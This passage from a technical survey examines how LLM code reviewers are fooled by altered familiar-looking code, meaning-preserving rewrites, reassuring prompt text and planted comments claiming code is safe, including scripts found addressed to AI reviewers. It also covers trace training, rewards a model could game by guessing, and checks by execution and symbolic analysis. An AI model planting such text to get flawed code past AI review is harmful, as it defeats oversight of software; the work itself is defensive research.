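| QwQ-32B | yes | 89.1% → 72.1% | 88.7% → 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 75.0% → 57.8% | 86.7% → 71.1% |
| Grok-4 | yes | 69.2% → 23.6% | 92.8% → 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 69.1% → 22.9% | 96.0% → 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 51.8% → 12.0% | 68.9% → 44.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 50.5% → 11.9% | 67.3% → 47.1% |
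| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 41.3% → 19.3% | 43.8% → 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no | 40.0% → 24.1% | 51.5% → 57.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | no | 28.3% → 9.4% | 19.8% → 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | no | 20.4% → 14.4% | 4.9% → 2.4% |

Scores fell by an average of 26.7 points with the basic prompt and 14.5 with the guided one. The four reasoning models scored far higher than the other six but lost more points. With the basic prompt, their average fell from 75.6% to 44.1%, while the others' fell from 38.7% to 15.2%. The reasoning models lost a smaller share of their original score (42% against 61%).

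The best comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, because DeepSeek trained R1 from the base model behind V3. On the rewritten programs with the basic prompt, R1 scored 57.8% and V3 scored 12.0%. This is good evidence that training for reasoning helps. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 also reason, and each lost about 46 points under the same rewrites, so the benefit varies widely between models.

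Naming the type of weakness in the prompt raised Gemini from 22.9% to 80.0% on the rewritten programs and Grok-4 from 23.6% to 72.6%. Evidently both could follow much of the rewritten code when told what to look for. But the prompt also gives away part of the explanation, and a reviewer of unknown code doesn't know which weakness to name. The reviewer could ask about each type in turn, but each extra question could produce another false alarm.

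Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model whose score rose. Lu and colleagues noticed that it recognised the inserted transformations, and they suggest that its training may have prepared it for them. But it seems instead to have started flagging nearly all the code as vulnerable. Its recall rose from 52% to 79% while its precision fell from 51% to 46%, which implies that its false alarms roughly doubled, from about 25 to about 49.

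The exact numbers may be unreliable. The recall figures imply only about 50 vulnerable programs in each set, so each program changes recall by about two percentage points. Juliet has been public for years, so the models may have memorised some of the original programs. Lu and colleagues also don't make clear whether the originals they compared against still had the comments and names that gave away the answers. If they did, removing those clues caused some of the fall.

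Similar rewrites disrupt tools that repair code after a review. In *Consistent or Sensitive?*, Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026) tested five tools that take a Java method and a reviewer's comment and write a corrected method. They rewrote 2,032 methods from GitHub reviews in nine ways, producing more than 10,000 variants. Each tool was scored only on methods that it had originally corrected exactly as the human programmer did, so every tool started at 100%. The most damaging kind of rewrite lowered the tools' scores by 28% to 45%. Swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and reversing its condition was particularly harmful. A change inside the lines that the reviewer had commented on roughly halved the odds of an exact correction, compared with a change earlier in the method.

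These falls probably overstate the practical damage. A correction with one unnecessary edit counts as a failure, even if it fixes the problem. On methods that all five tools had solved, swapping branches reduced the number of exact corrections by a tuned version of LLaMA by 45%, but its score on a looser measure that tolerates extra edits fell by only 14%. Chance also contributes, because a tool needed just one success in ten attempts to count as having solved a method. A tool that solves a method one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, even with the method unchanged.

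None of the five is a reasoning model, so the results show only that the weakness extends from judging code to repairing it. When Pirouzkhah and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average score of Llama 3.3 70B rose by 3 points, but DeepSeek-V3's fell by 4 and GPT-3.5's by 11.

### Ordinary text around the code

Along with the code, a review tool always gives the model some instruction about the task. It may also include the author's name, a description of the change or the result of an earlier scan. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how much this added text changes the model's verdict, even though it has no effect on what the code does.

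They kept each function fixed and varied three kinds of text. The first described the code's author, for example as a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. The second described the stakes or what the model should look for. The third gave the result of an earlier check. Each kind had two wordings, and each wording had a reassuring and an alarming version. They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, the fixed version of each, and 2,212 vulnerable Java and Python functions.

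The table shows the percentage of vulnerable C and C++ functions the model flagged after the alarming text, minus the percentage it flagged after the reassuring text. It uses the first wording of each kind of text.

| Model | Author: junior or expert | Stakes: breach or delays | Earlier scan: vulnerable or safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
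| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

Across all languages and wordings, 133 of the 144 differences were statistically significant. The average shift, as a percentage of the number of vulnerabilities each model flagged after a neutral instruction, was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the author.

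The description of the stakes shifted every model's results in the same direction. When the instruction included a sentence about avoiding delays from false alarms, the share of C and C++ vulnerabilities flagged was on average 25 percentage points lower than with the neutral instruction. A warning about security breaches hardly changed the share. The company running the tool usually writes these instructions, so it could accidentally weaken its own reviewer by asking it not to hold up the developers.

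It can be reasonable for a model to pay attention to such text, since inexperienced programmers may well write more vulnerable code and a previous scan is real evidence. But correct detections and false alarms rose almost exactly together, and precision stayed between 49% and 55% on a set in which half the functions were vulnerable. If the models had used the information to read the code more closely, they should have found more flaws without raising many more false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob that makes a model more likely to answer "vulnerable" but no better at recognising a vulnerability.

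Those precision figures may also explain why the models' verdicts shift so easily. Flagging functions at random would give a precision of 50%, so most of these models could barely tell the vulnerable version of a function from the fixed one. When a model can tell so little from the code, even weak hints from elsewhere can decide its verdict. The results for different types of flaw fit this explanation. The code author's identity shifted detection by 17.0 points for flaws that require following the program's state, such as using memory after it has been released, but by 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable surface form.

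GPT-5.2's correct verdicts also often lacked correct explanations. When the prompt named an expert author, the model changed its answer from "safe" to "vulnerable" on nine vulnerable functions. It identified the actual flaw in only two of them and was partly right about two more. In one case it reported a memory error that did not exist. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would count all nine changes as improvements.

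The main experiments varied the surrounding text, not the amount of reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons by default, was barely affected by information about the author or the earlier scan, but its results moved by 20 points with the stakes. GPT-5.2, probably with its reasoning off again, was also largely unaffected by the author. Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words, which stops an ordinary model from working through the code in its reply.

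In a simulated review pipeline, false reassurance in the text accompanying a code change made the models withdraw between 16% and 97% of their correct detections. Telling the models to distrust this text reduced the share withdrawn from 33% to 9% for GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 6% for Gemini. The share rose from 16% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had been the least affected model, and the five open models still withdrew at least 39%. As with comments, removing such text would be safer than telling the model to ignore it.

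### Comments that vouch for the code

Shahriar and colleagues cite evidence that recent models resist the same kind of reassurance when it appears inside the code, even though false comments lowered accuracy in output prediction. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability, and asked eight models to review them. He then added comments intended to suppress detection, such as a claim that a security team had already approved the code, without changing the code itself.

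| Model | Detected, no comments | Detected, with false reassurance | Detections lost | Detections gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
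| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

Losses don't clearly outnumber gains, which they should if the comments had deceived the models, and none of the differences is statistically significant. More elaborate comments, with invented review records or references to real security standards, worked no better. This is the clearest case in which the defence holds, but reasoning can't be the main explanation, because Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 are not reasoning models and resisted the comments as well as the rest.

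A likelier explanation is that familiar patterns helped the models find the flaws. Conventional scanning tools could detect every one of these flaws, and many were textbook cases, such as a database query built by pasting in user input. A model that has seen that pattern thousands of times will recognise it regardless of the comment above it. In a Familiar Pattern Attack, by contrast, the familiar code misleads the model. Thornton similarly suggests that detection depends more on matching known signatures than on open-ended reasoning. The flaws that his models missed most often fit this explanation. Four of the five commercial models missed a login check that leaked information through how long it took to run, and three missed a permission check whose result could become outdated before the program acted on it. Both flaws were hard to detect even without comments.

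The design can rule out a large effect but not a small one. Losing five detections and gaining none would still fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The scoring may also hide some harm. A flaw counted as detected if the model's response contained a keyword for it, and the false comments often named the flaw to deny it. A model that repeated the denial could therefore be credited with detecting the flaw. Thornton argues that any such bias cancels out because he used the same keywords throughout, but the bare programs had no comments to repeat. He found one such repeated denial in 14 responses to the more elaborate comments and gives no figure for the main comments.

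Every program was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The comments were also fixed in advance. In the open models, 10 to 12 detections disappeared when the comments were added, and others appeared. These changes may be random, since each test ran only once, but an adaptive attacker would care about the lost detections rather than the average.

Telling the five commercial models to treat comments as untrusted reduced their lost detections from 14 to 4. Thornton advises against deleting the comments, arguing that weaker models need the context. His evidence is that DeepSeek Chat fell from 93% to 89% when he removed them. But 89% is simply its score without comments, and by his own test the difference could easily be chance, so it isn't a strong reason to let the reviewer see an attacker's text.

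Attackers have started to try such comments. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts on the company's platform that contained thousands of lines addressed to AI reviewers, claiming that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's researchers added similar comments to 100 scripts confirmed as malicious or abusive and tested seven unnamed models on them. The comments did not mislead most of the frontier models, and large numbers of comments often made models more likely to flag the code, but one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. Very large files caused more trouble than the comments did, because a few harmful lines were easy to miss among the ordinary code. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis and asking about a specific kind of abuse instead of abuse in general. Naming the weakness similarly helped the models on Juliet.

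### Finding real vulnerabilities

Scores on isolated functions are close to guessing, yet frontier models now find vulnerabilities in real software. Shahriar and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them high-severity. People and automated tools have searched Firefox for years, so the remaining flaws are unlikely to be obvious. Finding them is strong evidence that the model can, at least sometimes, work out how unfamiliar code behaves.

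The two kinds of result are compatible because the tasks differ. A single function often doesn't show whether it is safe, because that can depend on what its callers have already checked. In an exploratory test by Lu and colleagues, coding agents that could look up more of the project reached explanation scores of 78% and 81%.

A record of real discoveries still isn't enough to judge how well a model resists deception, partly because it leaves out the flaws the model missed. Twenty-two discoveries would be impressive whether Firefox contained 30 such flaws or 3,000, but the model would have found most of them in the first case and under 1% in the second. Someone hunting for bugs can move on from a file that yields nothing, but a reviewer has to decide whether to approve a particular change.

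The other reason is that Firefox's flaws were accidental. Its programmers were trying to write correct code, and some of their mistakes fall in places where a model is good at noticing them. Suppose a model notices a flaw only when the code around it looks unusual, as it does for 90% of accidental flaws. The model will find those 90% and earn a deserved reputation as an excellent reviewer. An attacker who knows this can put a flaw in ordinary-looking code, and the model will miss it every time. The model's record on accidental flaws, though accurate, would not reveal this weakness.

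Getting better at finding accidental flaws might reduce that 10%, and a model that traces what the code does should find more flaws of both kinds, accidental and deliberate. But a model could also improve by learning more of the patterns that honest mistakes usually follow, which wouldn't help against someone who avoids those patterns. To distinguish these two kinds of improvement, testers could take vulnerabilities that a model already finds and place the same flaws in code that resembles a familiar, safe routine. They would also need safe versions of both the original and the disguised code, to detect a model that simply flags more code. None of the code review studies described here used this design.

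## Training models on what programs do

To resist an attacker who avoids the patterns of honest mistakes, a model has to work out what a program does. Models learn about code mostly from its text, so several research groups have also trained them on records of what programs did when they ran.

### What such a model would have to get right

If a model's reading of code followed behaviour and not appearance, tests could confirm three things:

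1. The model gives the same answer for programs that behave alike, however different they look.
2. It gives different answers for programs that look alike but behave differently.
3. It gets the intermediate states right as well as the final output.

A model can often pass the first test by only recognising algorithms, and can pass the second by assuming that every edit changes the result. Testers therefore need to mix both kinds of pair, so that a model can't pass with either shortcut. They also need to check the intermediate states, because a model can guess the right output.

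No method can pass the first two tests for all programs. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that no algorithm can always finish and correctly determine whether two programs are equivalent. Researchers can only measure how often a model is right on a sample, and an attacker can choose programs outside that sample.

### From a running program to training text

An execution trace records which lines of a program ran and what the variables held at each point. *CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model (CWM), an open model with 32 billion parameters that Meta's FAIR CodeGen team trained on such traces. The team collected Python functions from online sources and generated inputs for them with another language model and by random variation. It then ran more than 120 million functions and recorded the local variables before each line.

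For the altered bubble sort, called with `[3, 1, 2]`, a simplified trace would begin like this:

| Next line to run | Variables that have changed |
|---|---|
| `n = len(a)` | a is [3, 1, 2] |
| `for i in range(n)` | n is 3 |
| `for j in range(n-i-2)` | i is 0 |
| `if a[j] > a[j+1]` | j is 0 |
| `a[j], a[j+1] = a[j+1], a[j]` | none |
| `for j in range(n-i-2)` | a is [1, 3, 2] |
| `for i in range(n)` | none |

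The team turned each trace into training text by putting the source code first, with a marker where the trace starts. The text then alternates between the state of the variables and the line that runs next. An ellipsis stands for any value that hasn't changed. The traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files.

The model learns to predict this text piece by piece, as it would any other text, so it has to predict both what each line does to the variables and which line runs next. In the last row of the example, the usual bubble sort would make another comparison, but this program leaves the inner loop because its loop bound was altered. Training corrects a model that predicts the comparison if the training data contains programs like this one.

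CWM's training data probably includes some code that doesn't do what it appears to do. The team traced a language model's solutions to programming-contest problems, including incorrect ones. An incorrect solution often looks much like a correct one, but its trace shows what it does.

The team also had a language model rewrite about 75 million traces as ordinary prose. The team sees prose as an advantage because it can skip repetitive parts of a loop or mention general facts, such as that a step preserves the structure of a heap. This could be a disadvantage for altered patterns, because a description can easily skip a small edit, and general facts about an algorithm may not hold for the altered version. The team discarded descriptions that ended with the wrong output, but this check can't catch a wrong step in a description that ends with the right output.

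SemCoder, an earlier model with 6.7 billion parameters, relied entirely on prose. Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) trained it on "monologues" about programs they had run. A monologue summarises what the function is for, lists properties that always hold, and then goes through the execution with real values. Some work backwards, from an output to the inputs that could have produced it. SemCoder scored 63.9% on CRUXEval's output prediction, against 59.0% for GPT-3.5. But a monologue that begins with the function's purpose could encourage the mistake that altered patterns exploit, because the later steps may follow the summary instead of the code.

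### What training on traces has achieved

The best evidence that traces help comes from a smaller experiment in *CWM*, which compared two models with 8 billion parameters trained on similar mixtures of data, one with traces and one without. Traces helped most with the task closest to the training, CRUXEval's output prediction, where the model without them scored 44.6% and the model with them scored 73.9%. The gain was much smaller when the models had to find an input that produces a given output (45.8% to 51.5%), and there was none on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real projects (18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them).

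The full-sized CWM scored 66.6% when it predicted outputs directly, 87.7% when it wrote out a full trace and 94.3% when it reasoned in prose. The traces used 497 tokens, compared with 1,164 for the prose. On average, about 97% of the states and lines in a trace exactly matched the real ones. This direct check of intermediate states is encouraging, but it was done on ordinary functions.

Part of the 94.3% comes from reinforcement learning rather than traces. Before reinforcement learning, CWM scored 83.3% with prose and 87.3% with a full trace. Reinforcement learning then added 11 points to the prose score and almost nothing to the trace score.

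CWM had no clear advantage on a question about all possible inputs, the kind reviewers ask more often than questions about a single run. The team gave it 230 small programs and asked whether each one always finishes. With reasoning, both CWM and Qwen3-32B, an ordinary reasoning model of the same size, got about 94% right. With only a prompted chain of thought, CWM got 55% and Qwen 68%.

In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) independently tested CWM. One test used programs made by randomly nesting simple functions five deep. These programs have no familiar purpose, so CWM couldn't get them right by recognising them. It got all 70 programs with non-string values right, though with a sample this small, its true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. This suggests that CWM can follow unfamiliar code and doesn't just recall what functions usually return.

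CWM did far worse with strings. Its accuracy fell from 75% for two nested functions to 25% for five, although it had averaged 95.3% on single functions. If the mistakes were independent, accuracy for five functions should be about 79% (0.953⁵). Rahmani blames the way language models divide text into tokens, because the same characters can form different tokens in different surroundings. For example, a model may miss the separator `-.` inside `a-.-.b` because its characters may be grouped into different tokens there. This matters for altered patterns because some, including the vowel check, depend on single characters in a string.

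Long programs caused a different problem. Rahmani used programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables, and CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. Most failures began when the model wrote the wrong next line, after which every state was wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM still got 90% right after 128 shuffles. These programs had no loops, so the model had only failed to track its position in the code. In a program with loops, the next line also depends on the variables' values, so a familiar pattern could also mislead the model about which line runs next.

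### Rewarding correct predictions

Reinforcement learning can use real execution to decide which answers to reward. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model first learns from execution traces written in prose and then predicts the outputs of contest solutions written by language models. It receives +1 if its prediction matches the real output and −1 if it doesn't.

This reward doesn't necessarily favour tracing over recognition. Suppose that a share *a* of the training programs behave differently from how they look, and that a model which traces every program makes a mistake on a share *s* of them. A model that always gives the familiar answer earns

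(1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a

on average, while the model that traces earns 1 − 2s. Guessing therefore earns more whenever a is smaller than s. With one altered program in 100 and mistakes in 2% of traces, guessing earns 0.98 and tracing 0.96. If half the programs were altered, guessing would earn nothing on average. The calculation is an idealisation, but it shows why accurate rewards aren't enough if nearly all the programs behave as they look.

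Rewarding a model for correctly predicting a program's intermediate states makes guessing harder. *ExecVerify* (2026) describes a reward based on both the final output and the model's answers to questions about intermediate states. In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) insert print statements into a program and train the model to predict what each one shows, giving more credit to steps that matter for later ones. They write that models trained on outputs alone often reach correct answers through inconsistent reasoning, and they report state-of-the-art results for their own method.

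A model may already know the intermediate states of a familiar function, so it could earn the full reward for getting each step of an unaltered sorting function right without reading the loop bound. Rewarding steps is therefore useful alongside training on altered programs, but probably can't replace it.

### Training and testing on pairs

Training on pairs of programs exposes a model directly to altered code. Equivalent pairs teach it to ignore differences in appearance, while pairs that look nearly identical but produce different results teach it to look for the difference. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a game between two copies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, called Alice and Bob, in which Bob judges whether two programs are equivalent. The main experiment uses equal numbers of equivalent and inequivalent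 games. Comparison runs use almost entirely one kind, to measure what each contributes.

Bob trains on all his responses that reached the right verdict. Some of these will be lucky guesses, since there are only two possible verdicts. If Bob knew the answer to half the pairs and guessed the rest, he would be right on 75% of them, and a third of those correct responses would be guesses. Training on all the correct responses could therefore reinforce bad reasoning along with good.

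Li and colleagues' benchmark, EquiBench, measures how well models judge equivalence without such special training. It has 2,400 pairs in six categories, half of them equivalent, so guessing scores 50%. These are some of the results for the 17 models they tested:

| Model | C programs with code removed | Python programs with variables renamed | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.5% | 78.0% | 65.6% |
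| GPT-4o | 43.2% | 87.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 91.5% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 88.2% | 78.0% |

Reasoning models did best, and R1's lead over V3 suggests that training for reasoning helps. Prompting ordinary models for a chain of thought didn't help, and GPT-4o's overall score fell from 65.0% to 62.5% when prompted this way.

The C programs are the closest to altered patterns. In each pair, one program lacks some code that the other has, and the model has to work out whether the missing code ever had an effect. Only o3-mini did much better than guessing. Three of the models in the table did noticeably worse than guessing, so something in the programs presumably misled them. But the programs averaged 541 lines, so length may account for much of the difficulty.

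On programs for graphics chips, o3-mini was strongly biased towards answering "different". It recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs, which did the same calculation but organised it differently. It got 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs right, but Li and colleagues made those by pairing unrelated programs, so a model could do well on them by answering "different" whenever two programs looked different.

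Li and colleagues also made small edits to one pair of programs that o3-mini had correctly called equivalent. One program contained two instructions that make parallel threads wait for each other. Removing either one creates a bug, but o3-mini still called the programs equivalent both times. When Li and colleagues hinted that something was missing, it found the bugs and explained them correctly. This is only one example, but the model evidently knew enough to see the problem and didn't look for it unprompted, which is the same weakness that altered patterns exploit.

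Newer benchmarks make it harder to succeed by comparing how programs look. In one task from *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a system has to find all the matching pairs among 200 Python programs, which include near-copies that behave differently. For example, one program counts values greater than or equal to a target, and another counts only those greater than it. Two matching programs can also look less alike than two that don't match. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) uses pairs written in different languages, such as Java and Python, where the text is a poor guide to whether the programs match.

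### Whether models represent what variables do

All these tests look at answers. Vasson and colleagues looked inside the models to see whether they represent what a variable does or mainly what it is called. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven "variable roles" from research on how people understand programs. A "stepper" moves through a predictable series of values, a "gatherer" accumulates a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far, like `min` here:

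`if x < min: min = x`

The researchers labelled variables in 126,926 real source files and studied five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable's role from the model's internal activity. For every role and every model, the probes did better than classifiers given only the variable's name or the text of the code. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered the probes' score by less than 0.02, to about 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models therefore represent something about roles beyond the names.

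The results were less reassuring when an edit changed the variable's role. Changing the line above to `if x < 10: min = x`, for example, would make the variable hold the latest value below ten instead of the smallest value. In 81% to 88% of 1,698 such pairs, the probe gave the original code a higher score for the old role than it gave the edited code. But in yes-or-no classification, it still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited versions.

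So the edit usually moved the model's representation in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. This is roughly what one would expect if a model detects an altered pattern but still classifies it as the familiar one. The exact percentages depend partly on the threshold for "yes", which the researchers set using pairs less alike than an original and its edit.

A probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Vasson and colleagues tried to change the roles in code that models were writing by altering the relevant internal activity. They often removed a role, but the program then usually failed its tests. Successful changes were not clearly more common than with random alterations. Running the same probes on two models that differ only in whether they were trained on traces would show whether such training strengthens the signal the probes detect.

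### Removing familiar code or adding altered code

Bernstein and colleagues reject removing duplicates of familiar code from the training data, partly because finding every version of an algorithm would take a tool that understands what code does, and existing tools compare only text or structure. The researchers also cite earlier work, *CodeBarrier*, as evidence that removing familiar patterns makes models generalise worse without much reducing the bias.

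Finding the copies may be easier than they suggest. A company could run short functions on the same inputs and group those with matching outputs, without using a model to interpret the code. This would miss code it couldn't run, and matching outputs on a few inputs don't prove equivalence, but it would find many copies that a text comparison misses. The harm to the model's general ability is a stronger objection than the difficulty of finding copies.

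Adding altered versions avoids this problem, because the model still learns the algorithm but also learns that code resembling it may do something else. CWM's training included a version of this. The team introduced bugs into working functions from real projects, for example by replacing an operator or swapping two variables, and kept only the changes that made a test fail. Another model then tried to repair the functions, and CWM trained on records of those attempts. However, a failing test signals that there is a bug to find, and a reviewer reading an altered pattern gets no such signal.

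### Unseen patterns and adaptive attackers

Nobody appears to have published a test of CWM, SemCoder or any similar model on Familiar Pattern Attacks. Their scores on new functions show that they can trace code they haven't seen before. That ability is necessary for resisting altered patterns but not sufficient, because an altered pattern resembles familiar code that gives a different answer. Rahmani's nested functions didn't include this kind of misleading resemblance.

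A convincing test would need to separate several kinds of generalisation. A model trained on altered vowel checks might handle the same edit in a new program, but miss a different edit to a vowel check. It might handle both edits and still miss an altered primality check. Testers would therefore have to keep whole algorithms and whole kinds of edit out of the training data, and include an unaltered version of each test program as a control.

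Writing out full traces might help here, because the model has to give the next line and a set of values at every step, with no room for a remark such as "this is bubble sort". But, as with any chain of thought, the model could still write the familiar next step instead of the correct one. Meta has released CWM, so researchers could easily test this by comparing its trace and prose modes on the same altered patterns.

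No published study appears to have tested such training against an adaptive attacker either. Bernstein and colleagues tested only a warning in the prompt, and testing a trained model would require a new search for patterns after the training.

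## Running the program and analysing it formally

A model trained on execution traces still has to predict what a program does, so an attacker can still look for programs that it gets wrong. The Python interpreter instead executes `range(n-i-2)` as written, even though the surrounding code looks like bubble sort. Tools that compare two programs, solve for the inputs that cause an error, or check a mathematical proof aren't misled by familiar-looking code either. Like the interpreter, they can still fail or take too long.

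### Running code in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a temporary virtual machine, that keeps a program away from real files, passwords and networks. The tester supplies the program and an input, and gets back the result and, if needed, a log of which lines ran. This establishes what the program did on that input in that environment, but not what it would do in other cases.

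The altered bubble sort never moves the last item. These are its results for all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3:

| Input | Result | In order? |
|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | yes |
| `[2, 1, 3]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | yes |
| `[1, 3, 2]` | `[1, 3, 2]` | no |
| `[2, 3, 1]` | `[2, 3, 1]` | no |
| `[3, 1, 2]` | `[1, 3, 2]` | no |
| `[3, 2, 1]` | `[2, 3, 1]` | no |

Testing the function on a sorted list and then on the nearly sorted `[2, 1, 3]` would give two correct results and miss the fault, although `[1, 3, 2]`, which is just as close to sorted, would expose it. The function succeeds only when the largest number is already last, so random lists are better tests. Ten different numbers in random order meet that condition one time in ten, so testing two such lists would expose the fault 99% of the time.

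The vowel check with the missing `u` is harder to catch this way, because it is wrong about only one of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters. A test of 20 randomly picked letters would miss the fault about 68% of the time. If only one input in a million exposes a fault, a thousand random tests miss it 99.9% of the time. Accidental faults can be this rare too, but an attacker has a reason to prefer rare ones.

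Familiar Pattern Attacks, at least in their basic form, are unusually easy to expose by running the code, because the altered function's input is fixed and the reviewer doesn't have to guess it. Running `is_vowel('u')` once shows that it returns false, and therefore which branch the program takes. A review tool could find every call with only fixed inputs, run those calls in a sandbox, and give the model the results along with the code. Bernstein and colleagues did not test this. They also expect that other attacks could spread their logic over several parts of a program and be much harder to find, even for symbolic tools.

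Real code is often hard to run. It may need a particular library, a database or a password, and a reviewer may have only part of the project. Testers can replace a missing database with a simple stand-in, but the run then shows only how the program behaves with the stand-in. Some code also behaves differently under test, either deliberately or because it depends on the date, the machine or a network connection. A harmless run in a sandbox is therefore weak evidence that code is safe if its author may have expected a sandbox.

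Running code to check it also exposes the reviewer to whatever the code does. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on repositories containing malicious material. For every combination of agent and model, attacks succeeded most often and the agents raised the fewest alerts when the task was to run the repository's tests. Without isolation, running an untrusted project's tests may be the riskiest step in the review, even though it can sound like a precaution.

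### Comparing a program with a trusted version

To judge a test result, the tester needs to know the right answer, which a trusted implementation can supply. The tester gives both programs the same inputs and looks for differences in their outputs, a method called differential testing. For the altered bubble sort, Python's built-in `sorted` is an obvious choice, and a few hundred random lists would almost certainly reveal a difference. If the outputs never differ, the tester knows only that the programs match on the inputs tried.

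Comparing a program with a trusted implementation suits altered patterns well, because they resemble common algorithms, which have trusted implementations. But most of the code in a company's product has no second version to compare with. Two correct programs may also order tied items or round decimals differently, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. And if the trusted version contains the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

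Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, used differential testing to check 14 kinds of meaning-preserving rewrite before trying them on coding agents. They applied each kind at every possible place in three large Python projects and ran the projects' test suites, 42,971 tests in all. Every test gave the same outcome as before, but they describe this as "not a proof of equivalence" because the test suites don't cover everything the projects can do.

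The caution is justified because, in the experiment itself, Mahmud and colleagues combined several rewrites in each project without testing every modified version. They reasoned that if each rewrite preserves behaviour, the combination must too. That is true if each rewrite is safe on every program, but tests on three projects can't establish this. If a rewrite broke something in another project, they would have counted the resulting failure against the agent.

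### Solving for the inputs that go wrong

Symbolic execution replaces the numbers in an input with unknowns, so a three-item list becomes `[a, b, c]`. Whenever the program tests a condition, the tool follows both outcomes and records what each requires. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then searches for a case in which the result violates a stated property, here that the returned list is in order.

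The altered bubble sort tests one condition on a three-item list, so there are two paths:

| Path | Condition | Returned list | Out of order when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | a > b | `[b, a, c]` | a > c |
| No swap | a ≤ b | `[a, b, c]` | b > c |

On the first path, b already comes before the larger a, so the only thing that can be wrong is that a is greater than c. On the second, only b and c can be in the wrong order. Both cases reduce to a single condition: the result is out of order exactly when

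max(a, b) > c.

This covers every list of three whole numbers, including lists with negative or repeated numbers and lists that no tester would think of. It also explains the earlier table, because the third number is smaller than at least one of the first two in four of the six orderings. The solver can supply an example, such as a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and the tester can run the function on `[0, 1, 0]` to confirm that the result is unsorted.

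A solver can find a rare fault as easily as a common one if the condition that triggers it is simple. Given the altered vowel check and the usual one, a solver looking for a letter on which they disagree would return `u` without trying the other 51 letters.

The main difficulty is the number of paths. For a list of n items, the altered bubble sort has (n − 1)! paths, so there are 2 for three items, 24 for five and 362,880 for ten. For twenty items there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷, and a tool that explored a million paths a second would need nearly 3,900 years. Real tools merge similar paths and skip impossible ones, which helps a great deal on some programs and very little on others.

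This growth matters much less for finding a fault than for ruling one out. Every path through the altered function includes some inputs for which it returns an unsorted list, whatever the list's length, so a tool would find the fault on the first path it explored. To show by the same method that a correct bubble sort has no fault, the tool would have to explore every path. A search that stops early without finding a fault is therefore only partial evidence that the code is correct.

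Symbolic execution also struggles when the program calls external code the tool can't read, or when a condition is very hard to solve. If a branch depends on a cryptographic hash, a calculation designed to be practically impossible to reverse, the solver probably won't find an input that reaches it. Bernstein and colleagues consider the method too resource-intensive for large projects with many branches, data dependencies and external calls, and write that this is why systems built around language models rarely use it.

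### Proving a property for every input

The symbolic check covered lists of three items, but a proof can cover lists of any length. For the altered bubble sort, the proof is short enough to do by hand.

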